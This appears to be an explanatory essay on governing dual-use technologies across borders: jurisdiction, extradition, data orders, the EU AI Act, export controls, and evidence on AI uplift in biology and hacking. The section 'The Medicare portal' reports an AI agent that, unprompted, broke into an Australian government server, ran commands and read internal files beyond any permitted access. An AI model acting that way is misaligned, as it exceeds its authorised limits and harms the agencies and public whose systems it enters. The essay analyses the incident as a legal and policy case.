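# International governance of powerful dual-use technologies: extraterritorial law, diplomacy, treaties and force

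## What are these technologies, and why are their risks international?

A dual-use technology has both peaceful and harmful uses. Nuclear fission can power electricity plants or bombs that destroy cities, and the chemistry of pesticides is close to that of nerve agents. Since 1945 governments have tried to keep the peaceful uses and prevent the harmful ones. Because both the materials and the knowledge cross borders, much of that effort has been foreign policy: export rules, negotiations, treaties, inspections, sanctions and occasionally air strikes.

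Most of this experience comes from technologies that only states could afford. A nuclear weapons programme needs reactors or enrichment plants, a large trained staff and years of public money. Synthetic biology (the design and construction of genetic material, up to whole viruses), cyber tools (software for breaking into computers or disabling them), drones and advanced artificial intelligence (AI) need much less, at least for some of their uses. A non-state actor, meaning a person, group or company that does not act for a government, can buy or download much of what is needed. The harm also crosses borders, because ordinary air traffic spreads infections between countries and malicious software can reach other countries in minutes.

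### Attack, vulnerability and defence outside the state

Wittes and Blum (2015) state this worry in its most general form in *The Future of Violence*. They describe networked computers, biotechnology and robotics as technologies of mass empowerment, meaning widely available technologies that give individuals great power to help or to harm. They argue that the power to attack, vulnerability to attack and the means of defence have all spread beyond the state.

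The power to attack has spread furthest in computing. Austin (2015), reviewing Wittes and Blum's *The Future of Violence*, points out that writing malware takes ordinary programming tools and no infrastructure that a government could easily control, and victims often cannot establish who attacked them. Wittes and Blum expected the power to attack to spread similarly in biology and robotics. Uthoff (2015), also reviewing the book, gives the example of a crop-dusting drone that a well-funded terrorist group could use to spread anthrax.

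Vulnerability has spread because nearly everyone now depends on the same networks for money, communication and transport, and defence has spread because private bodies own or run much of what needs defending. Internet providers carry the traffic used in cyberattacks, while universities, individual researchers and journals handle biological findings that someone might misuse. To protect its citizens, a government has to work through organisations it does not command. Wittes and Blum call the result a world of "many-to-many" threats and defences. At the book's launch, covered in Brink News' *Could New Technologies Unleash a New Wave of International Violence?*, Blum said that the state used to protect people from other countries, and now has to reckon with 192 other countries, hundreds of thousands of companies and organisations, and seven billion people.

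National borders complicate the response to cyberattacks. One of the book's cases, which Kathryn Urban retells in American University's *Book Review*, is a hacker called OxOmar. He claimed to be Saudi, attacked thousands of Israeli citizens online and announced that he meant to destroy Israel. Whether he was a criminal, a terrorist or a party to a war determines if Israel should send an extradition request, share intelligence or use force. Each of those responses depends on a foreign government in a different way.

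Wittes and Blum think states still matter because, of the actors able to disrupt and deter attacks, only states have a reason to cooperate across borders. The last chapter of their book, *The Future of Violence*, sets out options for international governance, summarised here from reviews and the publisher's description. Urban reports that Wittes and Blum want more international policing and intelligence sharing, but complains that they never explain how the world would get from "liaison" bodies such as Interpol, which passes information between national police forces, to institutions that can operate on their own. The description from the publisher, Perseus Books, reprinted in A Sense of Place Magazine's *Confronting A New Age of Threat*, calls for more multinational forces, and for greater action both to protect weaker states that cannot yet police their own people and to protect others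 against them. Both proposals rest on a claim about sovereignty, that states all exposed to one another's citizens may come to accept shared responsibilities they would once have refused. Pringle, reviewing the book for Strategic Studies Quarterly, finds that claim persuasive but thinks the book trusts international law and norms too much. The options describe a general aim, to help or press states that cannot control what happens on their territory, more than a detailed plan.

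### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Wittes and Blum ask readers to imagine billions of people carrying nuclear weapons in their pockets. The philosopher Nick Bostrom works through a similar thought experiment in detail in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial) or some shade of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nobody can put a ball back, because a technology cannot be un-invented.

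Bostrom's main illustration is "easy nukes". In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard conceived the nuclear chain reaction, and it later turned out that a bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, both very hard to make. Bostrom imagines that a battery, a piece of metal and some glass had been enough. Szilard could try to keep the idea secret, but he would have to explain the danger to persuade colleagues not to publish, which would spread the idea. The United States could ban nuclear physics, but students and dismissed lecturers would wonder what the ban was hiding. Some would work it out, and foreign scientists would find it independently. Governments could confiscate glass and batteries, but they would have the political support only after several cities had been destroyed, and fragments of glass would still lie everywhere. Bostrom's optimistic version ends with informant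 networks, police raids on homes and summary executions for possession. He concludes that humanity was lucky that nuclear weapons are hard to make, rather than especially careful.

The hypothesis itself holds that continued technological development will at some point produce capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world first moves far enough out of what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. The default condition is roughly the present world order, and it has three features:

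- States have limited capacity for preventive policing. They cannot reliably stop every individual or small group on their territory from doing something that almost everyone condemns.
- The world has limited capacity for global governance. No dependable mechanism solves coordination problems between states when vital security interests are at stake.
- Motives are diverse. Many actors follow their own interest, and a few, whom Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at high cost to themselves.

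Easy nukes belong to what Bostrom calls a Type-1 vulnerability, in which mass destruction becomes too easy for individuals or small groups. Ease and destructiveness trade off. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small, bulky nuclear device, most cities would probably survive. If the same five people in the same year could make a pathogen that kills billions from a single release, civilisation probably would not last more than a few years. The reasoning comes down to a product, although Bostrom does not write it as one:

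*A* = *N* × *q* × (1 − *s*)

Here *A* is the expected number of successful attacks, *N* the number of people able to attempt one, *q* the fraction of them who would want to, and *s* the share of those would-be attackers who are stopped. Even a tiny *q* yields attacks once *N* is large. The product assumes that people with the ability are as likely as anyone else to have the motive, which may be false. Bostrom also describes vulnerabilities in which *N* hardly matters. In one, "safe first strike", a few powerful states have strong incentives to attack first, and policing individuals would not help.

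Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but he thinks nobody could reasonably be confident that it is false. He thinks a general ability to stabilise a vulnerable world would require far stronger preventive policing and global governance. Milan Ćirković, in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, answers that this skips two less drastic steps. Researchers could map in advance which lines of technology lead to dangerous capabilities, so that society could leave the black balls in the urn. Governments could also try to reduce *q*, because the apocalyptic residual is not a fixed group. People join it because of their experiences, and Ćirković argues that totalitarianism is an important one. If he is right, heavy surveillance could create some of the attackers it is meant to catch.

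### Is the world in fact becoming more vulnerable?

The economist Robin Hanson doubts it. In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a 2018 post on his blog Overcoming Bias, written when Bostrom's paper was already circulating, he noted that many people in technology believe small groups can do more and more damage with guns, bombs, poison, germs, planes or hacking. He had yet to see a data series showing such a trend for any of these harms. He added two supporting remarks to the post. The writer Kevin Kelly had claimed in 2012 that one person working alone cannot kill more people today than 200 or 2,000 years ago. Anders Sandberg, who studies global risks, had plotted an index of the lethality of weapons. It rose faster than exponentially up to the hydrogen bomb, but the AK-47 rifle and nuclear weapons were about equally lethal per dollar. The heavier weapons also needed big support teams, and Sandberg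 found no strong trend in the damage small actors do.

Critics of Wittes and Blum had made related points earlier. Harper (2015), reviewing *The Future of Violence* for the libertarian Cato Institute, objected that a greater capacity for evil does not automatically lead to more evil, because most people do not want to do harm and defences soon follow new dangers. William Galston, a political theorist who spoke at the book's launch, said that technological change may also strengthen the defenders of order, though sometimes after a delay.

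Hanson seems to be right about the historical record, but the record cannot test Bostrom's hypothesis, which concerns a capability that nobody has found yet. Nobody could have predicted the atomic bombings of 1945 from a 1944 chart of deaths per bomb. But this also means that past data cannot support the hypothesis, and Hanson's second objection applies to claims of this kind. He fears that policy built on extreme and unlikely scenarios goes badly, because equally extreme scenarios in which stronger government is itself the disaster are just as hard to weigh. Bostrom admits that he says almost nothing about those downsides.

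A better reply draws on the sceptics' own evidence. If the need for big support teams has kept heavy weapons from small groups, a technology that replaces part of a team's expertise would remove that obstacle, and past trends would not show the change until after it had happened. Harper concedes that virology may be an exception, where an engineered disease could do extraordinary damage before society's protections took effect, though he adds that controls on tools and monitoring of the field already exist. It therefore makes sense to measure ability directly instead of waiting for a series of disasters. Researchers have begun to do this for AI.

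### What individuals can do with these tools now

The most careful test in biology so far is a randomised trial. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience and gave them eight weeks in an equipped laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. One group could use only the ordinary internet, while the other could also use large language models (LLMs, the AI systems behind chatbots) from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers off. Participants had objectives, an inventory that included irrelevant reagents, and as many attempts as they liked, but nobody taught them the techniques. The core tasks were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus, which together modelled the process of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus was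 a laboratory vector that carried a fluorescent marker.

Of the 77 people with language models, 4 completed the core sequence (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 with the internet only (6.6%), a difference well within chance. The models did seem to help somewhat with individual tasks. In cell culture, 68.8% of the model group succeeded against 55.3% of the others, just short of statistical significance, and the model group was ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. After seeing the results, Hong and colleagues fitted a statistical model that pooled the tasks and estimated the gain on a typical task at about 1.4 times, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. One possible reason the gain was not larger, judging from the chat logs, is that the language models gave usable instructions for routine procedures but often produced wrong sequences and reagents for the DNA work. Participants in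 both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

The trial is good evidence that mid-2025 models did not transform what novices can do in the laboratory. It is weak evidence against a modest effect, because so few people finished that the study had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The investigators supplied the laboratory and materials and split the work into separate tasks, so a real attacker would have had a harder time than either group. However, the models tested are now more than a year old. Roughly one novice in seventeen also completed the core sequence within two months, most of them without AI, so *N* was already above zero before language models arrived.

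Other evidence is mixed, and results seem to differ between digital and physical work. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) cites a study in which novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with the internet on biosecurity tasks done entirely on a computer. The review also suggests that experts from neighbouring fields, whom Hong and colleagues did not test, may use AI to fill gaps in their knowledge. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* goes further, saying that AI systems help non-experts succeed at laboratory work they previously could not do. In its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the AI company Reflection describes giving novices five hours and one of two models to plan, on paper, the reconstruction of a dangerous virus. Reflection concluded that neither model helped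 materially, but it calls the study not statistically significant, and a comparison between two models cannot show what the novices would have managed with neither.

Cyber operations require no laboratory work, and a model's output can be the attack itself. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, tracks the length of the hacking tasks that models can complete on their own, measured by the time a human expert would need. In February 2026, the institute estimated that this length had been doubling every 4.7 months since late 2024, according to its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* Its estimate three months earlier had been eight months. Task length grows nearly sixfold in a year at the new rate, compared with less than threefold at the old one. Two models released afterwards, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, substantially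 exceeded both trends. The measure counts a task as within reach only if the model succeeds 80% of the time, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*.

This data series is the kind Hanson asked for, except that it tracks capability rather than harm. AISI describes its set of tasks as narrow. Defenders can also use the same models to find and repair weaknesses first, which is an example of Galston's two-edged sword. Still, the series shows that in at least one field, the expertise a lone attacker would otherwise need is measurably and rapidly becoming easier to obtain.

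### The weakest-link problem

Even if a rich, well-run state polices its own laboratories, networks and drone sales almost perfectly, its citizens are still exposed to the risks from everyone else's. The economist Scott Barrett says that some global public goods (benefits that reach every country whether or not it has paid) depend on the weakest link. The eradication of smallpox is the classic case. As long as the virus circulated in a single country, every other country had to keep vaccinating, so the outcome for all depended on the last and poorest places. Protection against attacks by individuals has much the same structure, since everyone's safety depends mostly on the states that do least.

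Suppose that of 50 would-be attackers, 40 live in strong states, which stop 99% of attempts, and 10 live in weak states, which stop 50%. On average, 0.4 attacks succeed from the strong states and 5 from the weak ones, for a total of 5.4. The table compares two ways of reducing that total. Its last column assumes that the attempts succeed or fail independently of each other.

| | Strong states stop | Weak states stop | Successful attacks on average | Chance of at least one |
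|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 99% | 50% | 5.4 | over 99.9% |
| Strong states improve | 99.9% | 50% | 5.04 | over 99.9% |
| Weak states improve | 99% | 90% | 1.4 | about 77% |

If the strong states cut their own failures by 90%, the total would hardly change, because they have only one percentage point left to gain, while the weak states have fifty. Each point gained in the strong states does prevent more attacks, 0.4 against 0.1 in the weak states, because more of the attackers live there. These figures assume that attackers stay where they are. If all 50 could work from the weak states, using them as safe havens, 25 attacks would succeed.

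The last column matters for technologies at the far end of Bostrom's scale, where one success is enough. Even the large improvement in the weak states leaves a 77% chance of at least one success. Cutting that chance to 10% with 50 attackers would require every state to stop about 99.8% of attempts. For ordinary cybercrime or small drones, the average matters, and a drop from 5.4 to 1.4 would be a great improvement.

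Blum concluded at the book's launch that states must care much more about whether other countries are effective and functioning. But a weak state must pay to police itself better while much of the benefit goes to foreigners, and it may have more urgent uses for the money. Other states therefore have to pay it, help it, pressure it or act without its cooperation.

### What each instrument acts on

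Instruments of international governance differ in what they act on. Some act on persons. Extraterritorial jurisdiction is a state's claim to apply its law to people, companies or acts outside its territory. International rules can also oblige other governments to police persons within their own countries. Export controls act on supplies by requiring a licence before anyone sends listed goods, software or knowledge to foreign places or persons. They are most effective at a chokepoint, a step in making or using the technology that depends on a few suppliers.

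Diplomacy and treaties work by persuading or binding governments. Sanctions try to change a government's conduct by cutting off trade or money, and can also target individual people and firms. Verification, which means gathering and judging evidence on whether parties keep an agreement, relies largely on facilities that inspectors can visit or satellites can see. Military strikes and sabotage destroy the same kinds of facilities. Stronger world institutions could in principle act on governments, people, firms and facilities. A lone attacker with a laptop or a small laboratory may have no facility worth inspecting or bombing, and a treaty reaches him only through a government willing and able to police him.

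## How far does a country's law reach abroad?

On paper, a government can apply its own law to a foreign attacker without waiting for a treaty. Extraterritorial jurisdiction combines three separate powers: to prescribe rules for particular people and acts, to adjudicate cases under those rules, and to enforce the rules by arresting people, searching premises and seizing property. A country's parliament can make it a crime for anyone in the world to hack the country's hospitals. The country's courts usually need the accused to be present for trial, although some countries allow trials in his absence. Its police can arrest him only within the country, or abroad with the other government's consent.

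### Who may make rules about conduct abroad?

Ryngaert (2015), in *The concept of jurisdiction in international law*, asks what link, if any, a state needs to a person or situation before it may apply its law to them. Traditionally, the link had to be territorial, which also kept states out of one another's affairs. States no longer follow this rule strictly and now widely accept several other links.

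OxOmar, the hacker in Wittes and Blum's book, shows how these links overlap. A passage that appears to come from the book, reproduced in the University of Vienna's *Ein Beispiel*, gives more of his story. In December 2011 he got into tens of thousands of Israeli credit card accounts, and a month later his group attacked the Israeli stock exchange and the airline El Al. Israeli bloggers placed him in Mexico, which he denied, and nobody has publicly established who or where he was. The passage assumes for the sake of argument that he was a Saudi citizen working from Mexico. On that assumption the claims look like this:

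| Basis | Link the state needs | Who could use it against OxOmar |
|---|---|---|
| Territory | Someone acts on its soil | Mexico |
| Effects | An act abroad does substantial harm on its soil | Israel |
| Nationality of the offender | Its own citizen or company acts | Saudi Arabia |
| Nationality of the victim | A foreigner harms its citizen | Israel |
| Protection of the state | The act threatens its security or basic functions | Israel, if the attacks were grave enough |
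| Universal jurisdiction | None, but the crime must be on a short list that includes genocide, piracy and torture | Probably nobody, since hacking is not on the list |

Three countries could therefore make rules about the same act, and so could a fourth if some of the attacked servers were in its territory. International law does not rank their claims.

The effects basis, which American courts developed in competition law, gives a country's law the widest reach. In the Alcoa case of 1945, a federal appeals court held that US law could cover agreements that foreign companies made abroad if the companies meant to affect American imports and did affect them. Almost any act online has some effect in almost every country, so to keep every country from being able to regulate every website, lawyers usually add that the effect must be substantial and foreseeable.

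### The Lotus case and the limit on enforcement

On 2 August 1926 the French steamer Lotus struck the Turkish ship Boz-Kourt on the high seas north of Mytilene, and eight Turkish nationals died. When the Lotus reached Constantinople, the Turkish authorities arrested Lieutenant Demons, the French officer of the watch, and a Turkish court convicted him of manslaughter. France and Turkey took the dispute to the Permanent Court of International Justice, the forerunner of the International Court of Justice. France argued that Turkey could not try a foreigner for acts aboard a French ship without a rule of international law permitting it. In September 1927 the judges split six to six, and the president's casting vote decided the case for Turkey.

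Under the judgment, a state may not exercise its power on another state's territory unless a treaty or custom permits it, but it may extend its laws and its courts' jurisdiction to acts abroad unless some rule forbids it. Turkey could prosecute because the deaths happened on a Turkish ship, which the court treated like Turkish territory, and it could arrest Demons because he had sailed into a Turkish port. If he had stayed in Marseille, Turkish law would still have covered him, but Turkish police could not have arrested him there.

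The judgment's presumption that states are free to legislate about conduct abroad has lost much of its force, while its ban on enforcing laws there has held up much better. Later treaties reserved most collision cases for the ship's flag state or the officer's own country, and many lawyers now expect a state to show one of the links in the table before it legislates.

The internet has made it less clear what counts as enforcement abroad. In 2000 the FBI lured two Russian hackers, Vasily Gorshkov and Alexey Ivanov, to Seattle with a fake job interview, recorded their passwords as they typed, and used them to copy data from their computers in Chelyabinsk, Russia. An American judge admitted the evidence. Russia's security service responded by opening a criminal case against one of the FBI agents for hacking. The two governments disagreed over whether an officer in Seattle can search computers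 in Russia, though neither doubted that the FBI could arrest the men in Seattle.

The ban on enforcement abroad causes the most difficulty where the local government controls little of its territory. That government has the right to make arrests but may be unable to, and foreign governments that could make them are not allowed to. Stigall (2013) examines this problem in *Ungoverned Spaces, Transnational Crime, and the Prohibition on Extraterritorial Enforcement Jurisdiction*.

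### From a stolen database to a courtroom

The 2022 theft of 9.7 million customer records from the Australian insurer Medibank shows how far a prosecution can get. The hackers put the records on the dark web.

Investigators first need evidence. Some of it is on the victim's computers, but attackers usually work through rented servers in other countries. Police commissioner Reece Kershaw's *Senate Estimates Opening Statement* describes how Australia's federal police and its electronic intelligence agency, the Australian Signals Directorate, worked with Medibank to reconstruct the crime. They placed the hackers in Russia, identified one alleged offender, and wrote a statement of case against him. Even when intelligence is enough to name a suspect, prosecutors need evidence they can show in open court.

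Prosecutors who need evidence held abroad ask for mutual legal assistance. Their justice ministry sends a request to its foreign counterpart, which checks it against local law, obtains a court order if needed, collects the evidence and sends it back. In 2013 a review group appointed by President Obama found that the United States took about ten months on average to answer such requests. Internet companies may delete connection logs long before then.

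Prosecutors can then formally charge, or indict, the suspect and obtain an arrest warrant without foreign help. To get him into court, they must wait for him to travel or ask the country where he is to hand him over, which is called extradition. Most extradition treaties require dual criminality, meaning that the conduct must be a crime in both countries, usually one that carries at least a year in prison. The two countries may have different names for the crime as long as both punish the same conduct. Many countries refuse to extradite their own citizens, and courts or ministers may also refuse because of the suspect's health or the treatment he would face.

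Even close allies can refuse to extradite a suspect. The United States indicted Gary McKinnon, a British man, in 2002 for breaking into dozens of military and NASA computers. He fought extradition for a decade until the British home secretary blocked it in 2012 on human rights grounds. British prosecutors then decided not to try him in Britain.

Russia's constitution forbids extraditing Russian citizens, so in the Medibank case Australia fell back on a financial sanction against the suspect, Aleksandr Ermakov. Under the sanction, anyone who provides him with assets faces up to ten years in prison, according to the Australian Signals Directorate's *Cyber sanction imposed on Russian cybercriminal for 2022 Medibank Private compromise* (2024). This was the first time Australia had used its power to sanction people for cyberattacks.

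Good figures on how many people indicted for foreign hacking ever reach court are hard to find. *To Catch a Hacker* (Eoyang, Peters and colleagues, 2018), written for the Washington think tank Third Way, gives the best-known related estimate: about 3 in every 1,000 cyber incidents reported to the FBI lead to an arrest. That figure includes both domestic and foreign offenders, and it compares arrests with incidents. One offender can cause thousands of incidents, so the share of offenders who escape arrest is probably smaller than 997 in 1,000.

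Individual cases suggest that whether a country can bring a foreign suspect to court depends mostly on where the suspect is. In 2017 the United States indicted four men over the theft of data from at least 500 million Yahoo accounts. Three of them, including two intelligence officers, were in Russia, and none of the three is known to have appeared in an American court. The fourth, Karim Baratov, lived in Canada. He waived his extradition hearing, pleaded guilty and was sentenced to five years in prison. Suspects can also be arrested when they travel. Czech police arrested the Russian hacker Yevgeniy Nikulin in Prague in 2016, and an American jury convicted him four years later.

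### ILOVEYOU: a suspect but no crime

On 4 May 2000, people around the world began to receive an email with the subject line "ILOVEYOU". Its attachment, a small program disguised as a text file, overwrote files, tried to steal passwords and mailed itself to everyone in the victim's address book. It infected millions of computers within days. Estimates of the damage run to billions of dollars, though nobody measured it carefully.

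Investigators traced the program to Manila within a few days and soon identified Onel de Guzman, a former computing student, as a suspect. The Philippines had no law against writing or releasing malicious software. Prosecutors tried using a 1998 statute on credit cards and other access devices, along with ordinary property offences, but the justice department dropped the charges in August 2000 because they did not fit or the evidence was too weak. The Philippine congress had passed a law against hacking and viruses in June, but it could not apply to de Guzman because the constitution forbids retroactive criminal laws. He could not be extradited to the United States either, because extradition required dual criminality, meaning that the act had to be a crime in both countries. Two decades later de Guzman told the journalist Geoff White that he had written the program.

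Gathering evidence and identifying the author, usually the hard parts, had gone well, and the Philippine police cooperated. But a gap in one country's laws protected the author from every other country's law, a legal example of the weakest-link problem. Cybercrime conventions try to close such gaps by requiring their members to adopt matching offences.

### Orders to companies that hold data abroad

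A state that cannot send police across a border can sometimes give an order to a company at home instead. In December 2013 a judge in New York issued a warrant for a Microsoft customer's emails in a drug investigation. Microsoft stored their contents in Dublin and refused to hand them over, arguing that a search in Ireland needed Irish help. The government replied that there would be no search in Ireland, because Microsoft employees could retrieve the emails from the United States. An appeals court sided with Microsoft in 2016, ruling that the 1986 statute behind the warrant did not apply abroad.

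Congress changed the statute in March 2018, before the Supreme Court had ruled, and the case became moot. The new law, the CLOUD Act, obliges providers subject to US jurisdiction to produce data in their "possession, custody, or control", wherever they store it. It also lets the United States make agreements with other governments, under which investigators in each country can send orders for data directly to the other's companies when investigating serious crimes. Britain's agreement took effect in 2022 and Australia's in 2024.

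These agreements remove much of the delay. The US Justice Department told Congress in late 2024 that British authorities had sent more than 20,000 orders to American providers in the agreement's first two years, while American authorities had sent 63 to British ones. The difference reflects where the large providers are. But the method works only if a company holds the data and has a presence in the country giving the order. It produces evidence but does not bring the suspect into custody. A provider will have little to hand over if an attacker runs his own server or uses encryption that the provider cannot undo.

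### Rules as the price of a market

Governments can also apply their law to foreign companies by making compliance a condition of doing business in their market. Article 2 of the European Union's AI Act covers any company that places an AI system or a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, wherever it is based. It also covers providers and users outside the EU if the system's output is used inside it. A Canadian firm that screens job applicants with AI for a German employer could therefore come under the act without selling any software in Europe. Fines for the most serious breaches can reach 7% of worldwide turnover.

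The act has gaps that matter for dangerous technologies. It exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. It also exempts research and testing before a product reaches the market, but not testing in real-world conditions.

The legal scholar Anu Bradford calls the wider spread of EU rules abroad the "Brussels effect". In her account, it doesn't require any foreign government's agreement and happens when the European market is too large for companies to abandon, the EU can enforce strict standards, and companies find it cheaper to make one product for everyone than a separate one for Europe.

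The best evidence comes from the EU's 2018 data protection regulation. Peukert, Bechtold and colleagues (2022), in *Regulatory Spillovers and Data Governance*, followed more than 110,000 websites from a year before the regulation took effect until six months after. Websites substantially reduced their connections to outside technology providers, including sites that the regulation did not legally bind. The regulation did change behaviour beyond its legal reach, although six months is a short period and using fewer trackers is a modest change. Other companies split their markets instead. Shortly before the regulation applied, Facebook moved about 1.5 billion users in Africa, Asia, Australia and Latin America from its Irish terms of service to its American ones, and several American newspapers blocked European readers.

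Both responses are plausible for AI. A company can withhold a product from one region or change its features there. In 2024 Meta withheld some of its models from Europe, citing regulatory uncertainty. Training a model safely for only one region is harder, so a rule about how a developer tests a model or protects it from theft is likely to spread further than a rule about what a chatbot shows its users. Neither kind of rule has much effect on a developer with no interest in the European market, or on someone who downloads a model and modifies it at home.

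### The Medicare portal

A breach in June 2026 tested several of these ideas together. An OpenAI agent, an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks on its own, was researching public medical spending. It was an internal agent without the safeguards that public models usually have, according to documents described in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. Early on 19 June, Australian time, it turned to a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for the public health insurance programme Medicare.

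The agent found a way to make the server run instructions sent through the public reporting interface, without an account or password. It read parts of internal program files and settings, listed files, and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records. Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles called the impact "relatively minor", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. He also described the agent's contacts with three other Australian sites, including the institute's, as entirely normal, which seems inconsistent with the failed attempt described in the documents.

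Australia has a claim to jurisdiction on several accepted bases. The agent acted on an Australian government system and had its effects there. A government might also invoke the protection of the state, but that argument is weak because the portal held non-sensitive statistics. Australia's Criminal Code extends its computer offences to conduct abroad with results in Australia. If the conduct happened wholly abroad and the accused is foreign, the attorney-general must consent to a prosecution. The United States can claim jurisdiction at the same time, based on OpenAI's nationality and probably on where staff ran the agent. Its main hacking statute also covers many foreign computers.

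It is less clear whom either country could charge. Software cannot be a defendant, so the possible defendants are OpenAI and the people who ran the agent. The lawyer Blaine Hattie, quoted in Information Age's *Experts say OpenAI should be charged for Medicare attack*, named unauthorised access to restricted data as a relevant offence, but called AI agents "a poor fit" for it. An agent has no legal personality, so it cannot have intent or knowledge. A prosecutor would have to prove that the company or person that deployed the agent had the required intent or knowledge, even if no one there directed or foresaw what it did. *Autonomous AI and unauthorised access navigating privacy and cybersecurity risks*, a general guide from the law firm Sparke Helmore, makes the same point and adds that collecting evidence across borders would be hard.

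Australian law offers one possible route to prosecution, because a court may attribute fault to a company whose corporate culture tolerated or encouraged an offence. Toby Walsh, an AI scientist at the University of New South Wales, thought the company should be prosecuted and said that its staff could have prevented the hack by disconnecting the agent's computer from the internet. However, a prosecutor would have to establish an intention to break in, not just carelessness.

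OpenAI also had no legal duty to report the breach to Australia. Its security team had documented the incident by 12 August but did not tell Services Australia until 10 September, when it emailed an inbox for tips from the public. Staff did not notice the email for almost 36 hours, and the prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after OpenAI sent the email. OpenAI and its rival Anthropic later told the Australian parliament that they would welcome a reporting law and acknowledged that they could choose whether to notify, according to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*.

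Prime Minister Anthony Albanese first said there would "obviously be legal consequences". Daily Excelsior's *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* reports that by 10 November it was still unclear whether the breach had broken any Australian law. Asked that day whether this was why OpenAI had escaped charges, Albanese did not answer directly, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

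Instead, his government announced plans for an AI safety regulator, compulsory and rapid reporting of incidents, independent checks of models, and penalties for firms that do not comply. It will also consider a "failure to prevent" offence, which would apply when a model engages in harmful conduct that its developer did not take reasonable steps to stop. Prosecutors would no longer need to prove a guilty mind behind the model's actions. Britain has used a similar offence against corporate bribery since 2011. That offence also covers foreign companies that do part of their business in Britain.

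The case resembles ILOVEYOU more than Medibank because the main obstacle was that existing offences were written for human hackers. The border mattered less, since Australia knew who was responsible and OpenAI had admitted what happened and does business there. The remedy also relies on market access, since the standards would apply to frontier AI companies that want to operate in Australia. Australia is a much smaller market than the EU, and *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system* (TimesLIVE, 2026) reports that earlier Australian technology rules angered Washington. But the Australian government can also decide whether to approve large data centres in which both OpenAI and Anthropic have partnerships. This pressure would not affect a foreign laboratory that ran the same kind of agent but did no business in Australia.

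### Objections to long-reaching law

Companies complain first about conflicting duties, such as when an American order demands data that another country forbids them to send. Under the EU's data protection law, a foreign court order alone is not a sufficient basis for a transfer unless an international agreement supports it. China's Data Security Law forbids companies to give data stored in China to foreign courts or police without official approval. The CLOUD Act lets a provider ask an American judge to cancel an order that would require it to break a foreign country's law, but only if that country has an agreement with the United States. Otherwise, the provider must rely on judges' general willingness to weigh foreign interests.

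Governments sometimes deliberately create conflicts with foreign law by passing blocking statutes, which forbid companies to obey specified foreign laws. The EU adopted one in 1996 against American sanctions on Cuba, Iran and Libya, and updated it in 2018 after the United States left the nuclear agreement with Iran. Total and other large European companies withdrew from Iran anyway, because they feared losing American business and finance more than they feared a European penalty.

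That outcome supports a more basic complaint, that extraterritorial law is often just an exercise of power. The accepted bases for jurisdiction overlap and nobody ranks them, so in practice a country's reach depends on how many companies need its market, banks or cloud providers. The United States and the EU can regulate firms all over the world in a way the Philippines cannot, and people in smaller countries live with rules made by legislatures they did not elect. The usual reply is that a foreign company accepts the rules when it chooses to enter the market. This is convincing for a company that sells a product in Europe, but less so for one whose output reaches Europe through a customer, and least so where the market is so large that staying out would ruin the business. Reciprocal agreements like those under the CLOUD Act answer the complaint better, because the other government has consented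 and gets something in return.

Wittes and Blum reply that the older model of law, based on separate territories, no longer protects people. In the passage reproduced on the University of Vienna page, they describe traditional law as sorting every case into opposites: territorial or extraterritorial, citizen or alien, crime or war. These labels determine what a threatened state may do alone and what needs another state's consent. But a government can apply them only after it knows who attacked and from where, which nobody ever publicly established in OxOmar's case. States also choose the labels differently. Most European countries treat terrorism as a crime, whereas the United States and Israel also treat it as something like war, so one government may consider a response lawful while another considers it an outrage.

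Wittes and Blum are right that location has become a poor guide to danger, but the cases suggest a narrower reform than a general retreat from sovereignty. States already have ample authority to make rules about foreign hackers. They more often lack a matching offence in the other country's law, timely evidence or a government willing to make the arrest. Giving police more freedom to act on foreign soil would help with the last problem, but Russian officers could then claim the same freedom in Seattle. Wittes and Blum's domestic proposals avoid this difficulty, because a country can impose duties on any company that sells there without arresting anyone abroad. According to the American University review, the proposals would require manufacturers of cyber, biological and robotic components to build in safety features, much as car makers must fit airbags, and would set standards of liability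 for software.

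## Can export controls stop dangerous technology from spreading?

An attacker whom no police force can arrest may still need something he cannot make himself. If a government cannot reach the buyer abroad, it can use export controls to require the supplier at home to get a licence before exporting.

### From the list to the penalty

In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs most controls on dual-use goods. It keeps a list that describes each item by measurable properties. Entry 3A090, for example, covers AI chips above certain levels of processing performance. An exporter checks the product against the list, then checks the destination, the buyer and the intended use, because any of these can make a licence necessary.

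Officials reviewing an application try to find out who will really use the goods. They can ask the end user for a signed statement, compare names with the Entity List (a blacklist of foreign companies and institutions), and visit the buyer to see whether an earlier shipment is still there. They may refuse, approve, or approve with conditions. Anyone who deliberately exports without a required licence risks up to 20 years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million per violation. Sellers cannot protect themselves by asking no questions, because American rules treat awareness that something is highly probable as knowledge of it.

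### Four groups of suppliers

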